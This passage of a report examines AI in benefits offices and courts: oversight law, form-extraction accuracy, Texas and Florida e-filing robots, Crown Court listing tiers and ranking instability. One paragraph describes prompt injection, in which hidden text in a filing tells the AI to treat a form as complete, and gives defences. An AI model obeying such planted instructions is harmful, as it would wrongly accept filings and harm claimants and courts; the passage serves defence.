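Refusing the claim because the month has passed, by contrast, takes away the benefit, so it is significant under both the EU and UK data protection rules. In the UK, the Social Security Act 1998 gives the department a legal basis by allowing a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. The department would still have to provide the safeguards, and meet the stricter conditions if the decision were based partly on health data. In the EU, a system intended to refuse claims would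 also be hard to describe as procedural. The simplest legal arrangement in both places is probably to let software return the form but have a person decide before the office closes the claim.

Under that arrangement, the office can still return a form by mistake. If the claimant filled in the savings section and the model missed it, the letter requests information the office already has. A right to human intervention helps only if the letter mentions it and somebody answers the claimant.

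### The United States, Canada and India

The White House's budget office set out the US federal rules in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, including access to important government services. As under the EU's AI Act, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Agencies had a year to comply with requirements to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Officials can waive these requirements in some circumstances. The memorandum covers executive agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not the federal or state courts.

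Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is easier to apply because it ties human involvement to the harm a decision could do. Since 2020 federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which puts each system at one of four levels. At levels I and II, where the effects are minor or moderate and likely to be reversible, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers software that only supports an official's decision. A system that returns forms to claimants would probably be put at a low level if they could easily correct the forms, and at a higher one if a missed deadline could end a claim.

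India has draft rules for AI in its courts, which had more than 55 million pending cases in June 2026. According to Business Standard's *Smart Courts* (2026), the rules would let courts use AI for filing, scheduling and record-keeping, but not to decide cases or assess evidence. A person would still have to verify AI outputs. The draft therefore treats scheduling as routine, an assumption the advocate Malak Bhatt disputes.

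### How good the check has to be

The EU requires effective human oversight, the US requires suitable oversight, and the UK requires meaningful involvement. None of these rules sets a share of errors that the checker must catch, a minimum time for each case or a maximum number of cases a day. Even Canada, which requires a person to make the final decision at the higher levels, does not specify how closely that person must look at the file.

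Suppose the software gets 20 of every 1,000 forms wrong, and one checker finds 18 of the errors while another finds two. Both may be competent, trained and authorised to overrule the software, and may have attended the same presentation on automation bias. The second checker's office could satisfy much of Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act on paper while missing 18 of the 20 errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this weakness in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but it only requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. People can know about the bias and still be subject to it, and whether warnings make them check better is an empirical question. The duty to enable awareness also falls on the provider, which doesn't control some causes of the bias, such as staff motivation and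 how the employer organises the work. For example, the provider can't stop a manager from giving one clerk 600 records to check in a morning. Article 26 covers part of this gap by requiring the deployer to provide competent people.

Enforcement is difficult too. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, somebody has to show what an unbiased person would have decided, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that many decisions have no such agreed answer. This problem is smaller for clerical work than for decisions such as asylum claims. Careful reviewers can usually agree on the date written on a form, so an office or a regulator could count how often a checker missed a wrong date, although the law does not require anyone to do so.

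Laux and Ruschemeier want the EU's technical standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias. Those standards could eventually define "effective" in a way an office can test, but the European Parliament reports that only one had come out by October 2026, and it covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

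## Processing forms and filings

The way software processes each form partly determines how many errors a human checker has to catch. Processing a form usually takes six steps: turn the scan into text, identify the document, extract the facts, check them against the rules, compare them with the existing record, and then accept, return or route the form. An office can use rule-based software, a classifier or general-purpose AI at each step, and the best choice for one step may work poorly for the next.

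### Reading the document

When a claimant types answers into an online form, software can use fixed rules to copy each answer directly into the matching database field. A scanned form is an image, so software must first convert it to text. Ordinary text recognition uses a trained model that matches shapes to characters, which is cheap and works well on clean print. A general-purpose model also draws on what such documents usually contain. This helps it read poor handwriting, but it may produce a likely word instead of the one on the page.

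Mistakes in text recognition are hard to repair later. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a comparison of language models on noisy forms and receipts, concludes that a stronger model cannot recover information lost at this step. An office can reduce the risk by giving the model the image as well as the text. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,777 US government forms, and the stronger models did best with both the image and text that kept the page's layout.

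Rules are enough to identify a document if every form has a number printed in the same corner. Court filings often have no such number, but a busy court can train a classifier on the thousands of filings its clerks have already sorted. General-purpose AI is more useful for rare documents and letters, for which nobody has collected examples.

Software that misidentifies a document's type can go on to look for the wrong facts, because the type usually determines which facts it looks for. *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this problem and notes that documents with similar layouts are easy to confuse. For instance, software that mistakes a change-of-address form for a new claim may look for a medical condition, which the form has no field for.

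The three approaches differ most in extraction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 750 synthetic cheques, each with a payee, amount, date and bank. Text recognition with hand-coded rules did not get all four fields right on any cheque. GPT-4.1, the best commercial general-purpose model tested, got all four right on 45% of the cheques, and a small open model that the team had trained further on 2,998 labelled cheques did so on 89%.

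But a model trained on one kind of document can fail on another. A second model from the same family did almost as well on the original cheques. The team then gave it 400 Indian-style cheques, and it produced the date 06/05/2024 for every one, because all its training examples came from 2024. An office that receives 100,000 copies of one form a year should probably train a model for it and retest the model whenever the form changes. An agency whose documents vary too much for that has a better case for using general-purpose AI.

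### Checking the fields and deciding what to do

Once the facts are in a database, rules are usually the best way to check them. A rule can test whether the claimant has paid the fee or whether a date is in the future, and staff can see which test a form failed. Patel and colleagues found that dates were the hardest field for every commercial system. They recommend checking the format and range of each date rather than collecting more training data.

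General-purpose AI is worth considering only if checking a requirement involves understanding text, for example to see whether a doctor's letter mentions the condition on the form. In the EU, using AI this way could turn a procedural check into an evaluation of the claim, which affects the check's legal status.

An office can also check whether each extracted value appears somewhere in the recognised text. This catches some invented values, but *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a test of models on document extraction, found that a value can be on the page and still be wrong for the field. If the model copies a claimant's date of birth into the field for the date of injury, the error will pass the check.

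Comparing a form with the existing record takes more than one method. Rules can match case numbers and dates of birth exactly, while a trained matching model or general-purpose AI can suggest that "M. Lopez Garcia" and "Maria Lopez-Garcia" are the same person. It is safer to have the model read the form without access to the record and then use rules to compare the two, because a model given the record might copy its date instead of the one on the form.

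A similar problem may arise within a single document if a model makes related fields agree when they differ. *CARLAR Influence* (2026), an exploratory study of cheques, considers this possibility, though agreement alone does not prove it has happened. If one model reads both the amount in figures and the amount in words, a match is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that both were read correctly. Two separate systems give a better check. The Maricopa County Clerk of the Superior Court's *AI Initiative* describes an Arizona office that pairs two document readers and compares their confidence levels to decide whether a person should review the document.

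The last step, accepting, returning or routing the form, directly affects people, so there is a strong case for leaving it to rules that staff can inspect. A classifier can still suggest which team should receive a letter. According to Smart Cities Connect, software in Charlotte County, Florida, extracts the data from a filing if it finds nothing to correct and sends any questionable filing to staff, whose changes then go back into the system's knowledge base.

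However, rules are easy to correct only if somebody understands them. In the *Letter to Chief Justice Muniz re Clerk Marshall* (2025), a Florida court complains of errors in how its clerk's office assigned cases. Senior staff had blamed a computer algorithm that nobody in the office knew how to correct.

### Electronic filing in Texas and Florida

Several counties in Texas and Florida automate all or most of the processing of electronic court filings. Their systems are mostly purpose-built, so their results are weak evidence of how well a general-purpose model would do. Many of the figures also come from Tyler Technologies, which sells the software.

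Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a set of slides for the Texas Judicial Council, describes five software robots. The first monitors the queue for new filings and locks each one so that a clerk does not start on it too. The second downloads the document and classifies it. The third compares what the filer entered online with what the document contains, and the fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing. The fifth dockets it in the clerk's case system. Court Tech Bulletin's *Clerk Bot* (2017) explains that an early version of this product entered data by recording the steps that staff took on screen and replaying them with data from each new document.

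By the vendor's count, the Tarrant robots handled 18,358 of the 93,593 filings in three county courts in the year to April 2024, more than any member of the office's staff. They returned 220, or about 1.2%. That rate could be low because lawyers prepared their filings well, because the robots received the easy ones or because they accepted filings with defects, so it doesn't measure how often the robots made mistakes.

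A National Center for State Courts case study describes how software for processing filings improved at a Texas court. The court started with one type of case, and the software got about 60% right. Staff reviewed and corrected its decisions, and the developers trained the models on data from each clerk's office. After accuracy rose to almost 95%, the court added other case types. The Center calls this better than human performance but doesn't give an accuracy figure for the staff or explain what counted as right.

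About four in ten of the software's decisions were wrong at first, so the court could not have let it work alone from the start. Staff had to do extra work for months or longer before the software saved them any. A general-purpose model might start well above 60% accuracy because it needs less training on local documents, but the court would still have to find out which local practices it got wrong.

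The software also worked too fast for the staff who reviewed its output. It ran through the weekend, so on Monday mornings they found two and a half days' worth of approved filings waiting for review. They felt permanently behind, and the court now runs the software only during business hours. The case study doesn't name the county, but the Texas Judicial Council's *Report and Recommendations* (2024) records that Tarrant County stopped running its robots on nights and weekends for much the same reason.

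The clerk's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, began using software to sort documents in 2018, starting with a few types. Staff checked every sorted document, and the software was right 98% to 99% of the time, according to Brunette in *Humanizing Justice*, a Thomson Reuters article. Checking everything is expensive, but it is the right way to begin, because an office that checks only the documents the software flags as doubtful will miss its mistakes in the others.

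It is less clear how much of Palm Beach's work now happens without people. Tyler Technologies' 2024 slides mention "hands off processing" of over 40% of filings. The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Annual Budget* for fiscal year 2025 says only that the office processed about 40% of court filings with AI, which could include filings that staff also reviewed. Sal (2025), who runs AI automation at Tyler, reports in *On the Docket* that by December 2025 the office was automating more than 50,000 documents a month, with people reviewing about half. An office comparing products should ask whether "automated" means that nobody looked at the document.

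Sal also presents another county's 85% accuracy as a success that built staff trust. That county had chosen simple filings, such as changes of address. If 85% is the share of filings the software processed correctly, it got 15 of every 100 simple filings wrong, which would be acceptable only if people were still checking its work.

Dallas County receives nearly 200,000 electronic envelopes a month, each holding one or more filings. *How Dallas County Scaled AI Without Sacrificing Oversight* (Sal, 2026) describes how the county began with lower-risk work and had clerks validate the outputs before expanding its use of AI. The county's court technology manager says filings used to wait 48 hours and now reach judges within a day.

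Some of the work in Palm Beach is more sensitive than filing. Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) lists reviewing applications for indigency, in which people ask the court to recognise that they cannot afford its costs. An error there could do more harm than a misfiled motion, and accuracy on motions does not show how often such errors occur.

### How accurately general-purpose models read forms

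General-purpose models are already good at extracting data from clean, typed forms. In Barzelay and colleagues' tests, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted 98.0% of fields correctly. It got every field right on 82.8% of forms, a lower figure because one mistake among a dozen fields means the form is not fully correct. The test was easier than most office work because it used only single pages with typed entries and left out tick boxes.

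Scan quality can matter more than the choice between two good models. When the team reduced the image resolution from 200 to 50 dots per inch, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than two percentage points, but GPT-4o fell from 94.8% to 65.7%. An office should therefore test a model on its own scans, including faxes and phone photos, rather than on the clean copies in a supplier's demonstration.

Handwriting is much harder. Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, tested nine models on 49 real maternity records from South African clinics. Staff there write in a hurry, use their own abbreviations and squeeze notes between the boxes. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, got about 85% of fields right. Many of those fields were blank, though, and on the filled-in fields the models scored 78% and 76%.

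Accuracy on dates varied widely between models and between forms. In a section containing only dates, GPT-5.4 read all of them correctly on the typical form, while the three Claude models read none correctly. But on about a sixth of the forms, GPT-5.4 also read none correctly. An office concerned mainly with deadlines would miss this if it looked only at average accuracy across all fields.

People also struggle with bad handwriting. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 difficult handwritten documents, two-thirds of them in Simplified Chinese. On a combined score for text, tables and formulas, people scored 77.1 out of 100 and the best of 18 models scored 71.9. The best model beat people on plain text but was well behind on tables, which are more like forms.

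Models and people made different kinds of errors. When people could not read something, they tended to leave a gap, whereas models filled it with fluent text. A checker is more likely to notice a gap than a sensible-looking word. The team used another language model to test whether the wrong text in each error was more probable than the correct text. It was more probable in 63% to 91% of the models' errors, depending on the model, but in only 49% of people's.

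Other errors are misreadings. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classified the mistakes that GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, made on scanned medical assessments. On cognitive tests, about a third of its 260 errors were misread numbers, and another 14% were numbers that were not on the page. On a behaviour questionnaire, poor scans caused about a quarter of the errors, and the model sometimes read the wrong row.

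An office could probably get better scores today with newer models than these tests found. Newer models are still likely to make the same kinds of error, because they work out what is written from context as well as from the marks on the page.

### Values that nobody wrote

If a claimant leaves a box blank, the model should leave that field blank too. In Pather and colleagues' tests, even the best model on this measure, GPT-5.4, filled in 6% of the empty fields. The models did not flag these entries as uncertain. An invented but plausible phone number or date looks like a correct entry, so the completeness check will pass a form that the office should have queried.

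A database field that accepts only values from a list can make a model more likely to invent missing information. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models questions that the material could not answer, such as the mood of a customer whose phone call nobody had transcribed. When GPT-5.5 could answer in ordinary prose, it correctly reported that the information was missing. When it had to choose a mood from a list, it chose one in all 20 trials, and it did the same in all 40 trials of a similar test about social media posts. But when a field accepted free text, it wrote that no quotation was available.

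Public agencies' databases are full of required fields with fixed options. Suppose a benefits form asks for marital status, the claimant leaves it blank, and the database accepts only "single", "married", "divorced" or "widowed". An AI model filling in the record has no correct option. Telling it not to guess may not help. In a small trial, such an instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5 when the field was required.

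Adding "not stated" to every list may help, depending on the model. In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 used an option of this kind every time, but nine open-weight models mostly ignored it. An agency might prefer open-weight models because it can run them on its own computers. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused to fill in the required format. A refusal stops the process, but staff can see it and deal with the form. An office should test the model on forms with blank fields and count how often the model leaves them blank.

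Models also correct people's mistakes when transcribing handwriting. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a test of handwriting recognition, gives examples of models doing this with students' work. This could be a serious problem in a legal document. If a witness writes the wrong address in a sworn statement, the court needs the address as written, because the mistake may be important.

### Missing pages, mistaken returns and hidden instructions

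A page can go missing when a scanner feeds two sheets at once or software processes only part of a long file. If the missing page has the signature, the office may return a form that the claimant did sign, and the claimant will probably complain. If the missing page lists a second medical condition, the office may decide the claim without considering that condition, and nobody will see a warning. Rules that compare the page numbers printed on the form with the pages the model received can catch most of these losses.

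When the software returns a form by mistake, the error is easy to overlook because the office usually receives only a corrected form, or nothing if the person gives up. The software's return count doesn't show which returns were mistaken. An office has to compare a sample of returned forms with the originals, and it should also look for people who resubmitted the same document unchanged.

The law limits a clerk's power to return filings, but the limits vary by jurisdiction. Rapid Legal's *Tarrant County Texas eFiling Guide* quotes a Texas rule that bars clerks from refusing to file a document because its format is wrong, but lets them identify the error and set a deadline for resubmitting it. An order of the 15th Judicial Circuit of Florida, which covers Palm Beach County, lets the clerk reject a filing that was sent to the wrong county or has an invalid case number. If software misreads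 one digit of a valid case number, a proper filing could look like one the clerk may reject.

If the software wrongly returns a filing, the person who sent it may miss a deadline. A tenant who files a defence on the last permitted day and has it returned overnight could be late even after resending it within the hour, unless the local rules preserve the original filing date. The office should record the arrival time before any other processing and have a person approve at least the returns close to a deadline. Slow manual work can also put deadlines at risk. In the Florida letter, the court complains that documents commonly waited seven to ten days for docketing.

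Software that follows instructions in ordinary language can be misled by instructions hidden in a filing. Someone could add text telling the AI to treat a form as complete, for example, and format it so that a person looking at the page would not see it. A general-purpose model receives the office's instructions and the document together, and it cannot always distinguish the words it should follow from those it should only read. Rule-based software does not have this weakness, and misleading text can only make a classifier choose the wrong category.

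The damage a hidden instruction can cause depends on what the model can do. If the model only fills in fields, the instruction can produce false entries, which later checks may catch. An agent that can also accept filings, open other cases and send letters could do much more damage before anyone noticed. An office can limit the risk by letting the model only extract data and having separate rules decide what happens to the form. It can also compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page and send any difference to staff. Without this comparison, the only sign of a hidden instruction may be an accepted form that should have been rejected.

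### A claim with one handwritten date

Suppose an office receives Elena Ortiz's four-page disability benefit claim on 20 April 2026. She has typed everything except the date she stopped work, which is the date the benefit is payable from. She has written it by hand on page 3 as 14 March 2025, and her 5 looks rather like a 6.

One rule confirms that the scanner has captured all four pages, and another correctly identifies the form by its printed number. A general-purpose model then extracts the typed entries without error but misreads the handwritten year as 2026. The context may have contributed to the misreading, since people often write dates in the current year.

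The wrong date is now in the correct field and format. Whether a check catches it depends on which wrong year the model produced. For comparison, the table also includes 2028, a cruder misreading.

| Check | Year read as 2028 | Year read as 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The date exists and has the right format | Misses it | Misses it |
| The date is later than the claimant's birth | Misses it | Misses it |
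| The date is no later than the day the form arrived | Catches it | Misses it |
| The date appears in the text the same model produced | Misses it | Misses it |
| A separate system reads the image and gets 2025 | Catches it | Catches it |
| An employer's record shows her last day at work | Catches it | Catches it |

The checks that catch the misread 2026 all use information from outside the model's reading, which the office may not have. A new claimant might have no employment record in the system, and a second reader might also mistake the 5 for a 6. If software has already copied the wrong date into the record, as with the custody date in the robbery case, the record will agree with the form.

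Ortiz also typed on page 2 that she has been off work for over a year, which cannot be true if she stopped in March 2026. An ordinary rule would not find a contradiction written in a sentence. A general-purpose model might, if the office asked it to look for contradictions in a separate step, but it might also raise false alarms about claimants who describe their lives imprecisely.

If none of these checks catches the error, the claim goes to an official without a warning. The official sees a complete form and a plausible date, and Ortiz loses a year of payments. The office could print the date in the letter acknowledging her claim and ask her to correct it if it is wrong. This costs almost nothing, and she is the person most likely to know when she stopped work, but it will not help claimants who do not read the letter closely.

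## Ordering and prioritising a queue of cases

A misread fact can also change how long a case waits, because courts use the facts in the record to decide which cases go first. Since October 2026, the Crown Court has made that decision under the National Listing Framework, made up of the practice direction on listing and several guidance notes. It is the first national framework for listing criminal cases, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's own announcement, *New Practice Direction on Listing will support criminal courts to prioritise cases*. By July 2027, each of the 77 Crown Court centres must publish a plan for applying it.

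### The human impact of delay

The Judiciary of England and Wales uses the term "human impact of delay" for the harm that delay does to the people involved and to the fairness of the trial. To assess it, judges consider the seriousness of the offence, whether the defendant is in custody, and whether anyone involved is a child or vulnerable. They also consider whether delay would weaken the evidence or harm anyone's safety, wellbeing or recovery, and anything else that would make waiting worse. Practical matters, such as which advocates and courtrooms are available, come second.

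Ordering cases by how much delay would harm them can put a minor offence ahead of a more serious one. A minor assault case could collapse within a year if the only witness is 85 and becoming forgetful, while a drug-dealing case that rests on police evidence and phone records may be little weaker after the same wait.

Leveson had recommended a definitive list of factors, each with an objective weight, in a form that could readily become a digital tool. The judges supplied the factors and sorted cases into tiers, but they did not give the factors numerical weights, so a program can't work out a case's priority by adding up points. Somebody has to weigh the factors.

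### Seven tiers and two kinds of date

The judge at the plea hearing chooses one of the seven tiers below. A lay witness is a member of the public, not a police officer or an expert.

| Tier | Cases | Usual date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any case involving a death, or a person so vulnerable that delay would have an exceptional impact | Fixed |
| 2 | Evidence that depends on lay witnesses' memory; a serious risk that delay will harm the evidence; delay likely to make it materially harder for a defendant or witness to take part; a witness likely to have to travel from abroad; significant contested expert evidence; or an estimated length of more than five days | Fixed |
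| 3 | Other cases that need lay witnesses | Flexible |
| 4 | Mainly police or documentary evidence, or otherwise suitable for a shorter trial | Flexible |
| 5 | Cases for a High Court judge | Fixed |
| 6 | Cases on the terrorism list | Fixed |
| 7 | Cases on the economic crime list | Fixed |

A case that fits several tiers goes in the highest, except that cases in Tiers 5 to 7 stay there whatever their other features. Those three tiers are separate lists, so a program that sorted all cases by tier number would wrongly put terrorism trials behind minor thefts.

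A fixed date is a specific day on which the court is highly confident of having a judge and a courtroom. A flexible date means the court reasonably expects to start the trial within a period of no more than a week. Staff should, as far as practicable, name the exact day at least two weeks before that period begins. A judge can depart from the usual kind of date, for instance if a flexible one would let the trial start substantially earlier.

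Some criteria are factual, such as an estimate of more than five days. Others need judgment, and the line between Tiers 2 and 3 is particularly hard to draw because almost every lay witness is remembering something. Under the practice direction, a case belongs in Tier 3 if delay would not affect its witnesses badly enough for Tier 2. But the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the Plea and Trial Preparation Hearing* (2026) advises judges to treat any one of the Tier 2 criteria, as written, as enough, and not to read them as examples of a general test of harm. Two careful judges could put the same case in different tiers, and a model's answer that matched one of theirs would then be neither simply right nor simply wrong.

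### Which steps software could take

Judges decide priority, and listing officers carry out those decisions. Officers match trials to judges, courtrooms and dates, but they do not assess the evidence or choose a trial's priority tier. They are also not allowed to move a listed trial to make room for one in a higher tier. Instead, they set out the practical options, and a judge decides after considering how delay would affect the people in both cases.

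| Step | Who is responsible now | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the facts that affect priority | Prosecution and defence | Extract them from the papers and list what is missing |
| Setting the tier | Judge | Prepare a proposal, with the page that supports each fact |
| Estimating the length of the trial | Prosecution and defence, with the judge testing the figure | Predict a length from similar past trials |
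| Matching trials to judges, rooms and dates | Listing officers | Draft a list |
| Noticing missing or conflicting records | Listing officers | Check every case each night and alert staff |
| Moving a listed trial to make room for another | Judge | Set out the options |

The practice direction lets court staff and legal advisers exercise some listing powers on a judge's behalf, but the judge remains responsible. A court that let a program set tiers by itself would exceed what the direction allows and go against the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of October 2026.

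Conventional software may suit some tasks in the table better than general-purpose AI. Matching trials to rooms, for example, means satisfying many conditions at once. The judge must have the right authorisation, the interpreter must be free, and the trial must start before the custody time limit. Conventional scheduling software checks each condition for every case, whereas a language model may produce a convincing timetable that puts the same judge in two courtrooms at the same time. The model would be more useful for preparing information for that software, such as by turning an email about a witness who is in hospital until May into a restriction the software can apply.

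### A burglary trial with a witness from abroad

Suppose prosecutors charge a man with burgling a phone shop, and both sides expect a three-day trial. The main evidence is a camera recording and fingerprints. Two shop workers will confirm from the stock records which phones are missing. They are lay witnesses, but the case does not depend on what they remember, and nothing else about it meets the Tier 2 criteria. The judge puts it in Tier 3, and it gets a flexible date.

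Suppose one of the workers mentions on the last page of her statement that she is moving back to Lisbon in August. She will probably have to fly in for the trial, which is enough for Tier 2. A model that misses this detail will propose the wrong tier, and other things depend on the tier.

| | Model finds the line | Model misses the line |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | 2 | 3 |
| Usual date | A specific day | Some time within a period of up to a week |
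| Moving the trial to another court in the same region | The senior judges of both courts must approve | Listing staff can arrange it themselves |

The witness may then have to book a flight and time off work before she knows which day she will give evidence. If the court does not reach the trial that week, she may have to fly home and come back.

Listing officers are unlikely to notice the error because a Tier 3 case with a flexible date looks normal, and the Judiciary of England and Wales's rule about missing or unclear decisions does not apply to it. The best chance of catching it is at the plea hearing, where the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for Practitioners* (2026) asks lawyers to be ready to tell the judge whether any witness is likely to travel from abroad, although a prosecutor who prepared from the same AI summary might answer no.

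The database should also accept "not found" as an answer, as with blank boxes on a benefits form, because this would give the judge a reason to ask about the missing information.

The court could avoid some of this reading. The practice direction lets the Senior Presiding Judge, who oversees the courts' work nationally, require the parties to supply listing information as structured data. If prosecutors had to tick a box about overseas witnesses, they would need to think about the question, and software could copy the answer without interpreting free text.

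### The pilots in Preston and Isleworth

J-AI, the AI listing tool being piloted at Preston and Isleworth, draws on technology the National Health Service has used to cut waiting times, New Law Journal reports. Ministers want to introduce it nationally if the pilot succeeds. After trying it, the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, said it "could really be game changing", according to Law Gazette.

Ministers and judges have described the tool's purpose in different ways. In February 2026, ministers told the UK Parliament that it was for predicting how long cases will take. The government's June announcement, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, described judges' plans for an AI tool that would identify cases ready for trial and group similar hearings. The Lady Chief Justice has spoken of flagging trials that may overrun or not go ahead. She has also spoken of identifying,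 in the longer term, cases that should have priority, which would come much closer to the judge's own decision.

A tool that only predicts how long a trial will last can still affect the case's priority, because an estimate of more than five days puts the case in Tier 2. If the lawyers expect six days and the tool predicts four, a judge who accepts the prediction may move the case to Tier 3 and give it a flexible date. A prediction close to five days therefore deserves more attention than one that changes an estimate from two days to three. The judges' guidance already warns against shortening an estimate to fit the diary.

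HMCTS plans to evaluate the pilot on administrative effort, the timeliness and consistency of listing, accuracy and rework, the use of court capacity, and feedback from staff and judges, according to Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*. Measuring accuracy and rework is useful because correcting the tool's errors could take more time than the tool saves. But none of the criteria directly measures whether vulnerable people wait less. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports that a review found the same gap across the justice system, where evaluations of AI measure efficiency but not whether it helps people.

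Another weakness is that HMCTS expects to publish an evaluation only if it decides, based on the findings, to extend the tool. If the pilot fails, other courts may never learn why. In a separate answer, Sackman said that any wider use would include processes for finding, challenging and correcting errors, and that people had overseen all the work in the pilots.

No results have emerged so far. In their July response to Leveson, the judges said they were still exploring the use of AI in listing with HMCTS. On 12 October the Ministry of Justice announced the government's full response to his review, with up to £5 million for case coordinators in every Crown Court, but the announcement included no findings from Preston or Isleworth. The coordinators may also help with prioritising cases, since part of their job is to find and resolve problems in individual cases early, including missing information.

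### What priority does to a queue

Putting one case first makes another wait, and in an overloaded court the delay grows every week. Suppose a court can hear 10 cases a week and receives 11, of which 6 are urgent and 5 are ordinary. If it always hears urgent cases first, it hears all 6 and has room for only 4 of the 5 ordinary ones. The backlog grows by one ordinary case a week, so after a year 52 are waiting.

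Other rules produce the same total but divide it differently. The table shows the waits for a case that arrives at the end of the first year, with each group's cases handled in order of arrival.

| Rule | Cases waiting after a year | Wait for an urgent case | Wait for an ordinary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 52 ordinary | Under a week | 13 weeks |
| First come, first served | About 28 urgent and 24 ordinary | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
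| Five places a week for each group | 52 urgent | 10 weeks | Under a week |

No AI ranking can remove the 52 cases. It can only change which cases they are, unless it also helps the court hear more.

If the software labels 3% of urgent cases as ordinary, about 9 of the 312 urgent cases the court receives each year will join the slow queue. By the end of the first year, a mislabelled case will wait about 12 weeks instead of less than one, and by the end of the third year, about 37 weeks.

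The court could not detect the mistake from its total backlog. When an urgent case is mislabelled as ordinary, the court hears an ordinary case in its place, so it still hears 10 cases a week and still has 52 waiting at the end of the year. The average wait for cases labelled urgent would look excellent because it would leave out the nine mislabelled ones. Staff would also miss those nine if they checked only the cases labelled urgent. To find them, staff would have to look through about 269 cases labelled ordinary.

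The Crown Court does not use strict priority, and its listing arrangements give ordinary cases some protection. A case in a higher tier does not automatically displace a trial that already has a date. When a judge reconsiders a case's priority, any delay beyond what the court expected at the plea hearing counts in the case's favour. Each court's listing plan must explain how it divides its capacity between tiers. Courts can also set up Short Trial Courts, which hear some short cases earlier than their tier would suggest if there is a realistic prospect of resolving them without a full trial.

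*Making trials run on time* (2026), by the barristers' chambers Pump Court, describes lawyers at a plea hearing wondering whether a defendant on bail, whose case has no priority features, will be tried in 2029 or 2030. An urgent case put in that queue by mistake could be delayed by years.

### Rankings that change when the cases do not

The simplest way to use a general-purpose model would be to give it 40 case summaries and ask it to rank them by urgency. The ranking would look authoritative and might be sensible, but the court would also want the same ranking if it asked again.

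In the closest test, *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used real records of people seeking help from homelessness services and asked language models to decide who should have priority. The rankings differed from one run to the next, from one model to another, and from the scoring systems that the services use. When the models compared only two people at a time, their choices were broadly similar to those of members of the public. This suggests that models can judge to some extent who needs help more, but it does not make them reliable enough to order a whole queue.

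The order in which a model receives material can also affect its judgments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, asked ChatGPT to compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of another chatbot, Vicuna. By changing only which answer came first, they could make ChatGPT judge Vicuna's answer better on 66 of the questions. The equivalent in a court would be a case that moves up the queue because its file came first in the batch.

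Small changes in wording and layout can have similar effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed details such as spacing and punctuation without changing the meaning. One model's accuracy on the same task varied by up to 76 percentage points. Both 2023 experiments used models that are now very old, and current ones are probably much less sensitive to such changes. But they still process the whole batch as one text, so a court should not assume that order and layout no longer matter.

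A model set to always choose the most probable text can still give different answers to the same question. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran one question 1,000 times on a model with that setting and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group affects how the computer rounds its calculations. Occasionally a tiny rounding difference changes a word. After the team rewrote that part of the software, all 1,000 answers were the same. A court could ask its supplier to make the same change.

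Another remedy is to shuffle the cases, ask for a ranking several times and combine the results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Found in the Middle* that this improved models' rankings. It costs more to run and deals only with instability. If the model gives too much weight to dramatic language, it will probably do so in every shuffle, and the combined ranking will have the same error.

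### Extracting facts and applying fixed rules

A court can instead ask the model a set of questions about each case separately, such as whether a witness is likely to travel from abroad and how many days the parties expect the trial to last. The model answers each question and gives the page where it found the answer, or writes "not found" if the papers don't contain one. A rule-based system then uses the answers to propose a tier. The burglary case needs only one rule, which proposes Tier 2 if a witness is likely to travel from abroad.

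Because the model reads one case at a time, the other files in the batch cannot affect its answer. If a lawyer asks why the case is in Tier 3, the court can point to the model's answer about witnesses, which a direct ranking would not provide, and the lawyer can correct it. If the judges change the threshold from five days to seven, somebody edits one number and applies the new rule to every case.

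The model can still misread a document or miss a line. Rules also separate similar cases. A trial estimated at five days and one estimated at five and a half fall on different sides of the Tier 2 threshold, although delay may affect the people in them equally.

A more serious objection is that some of the questions, such as "Is there a serious risk that delay will harm the evidence?", require judgment and have no factual answer. If the model answers yes and a rule therefore proposes Tier 2, the model has effectively set the priority, and the rule only makes the result look more objective than it is. It would be better to have the model collect the relevant facts, such as a witness's age and illness and the date of the incident, and leave the question to the judge.

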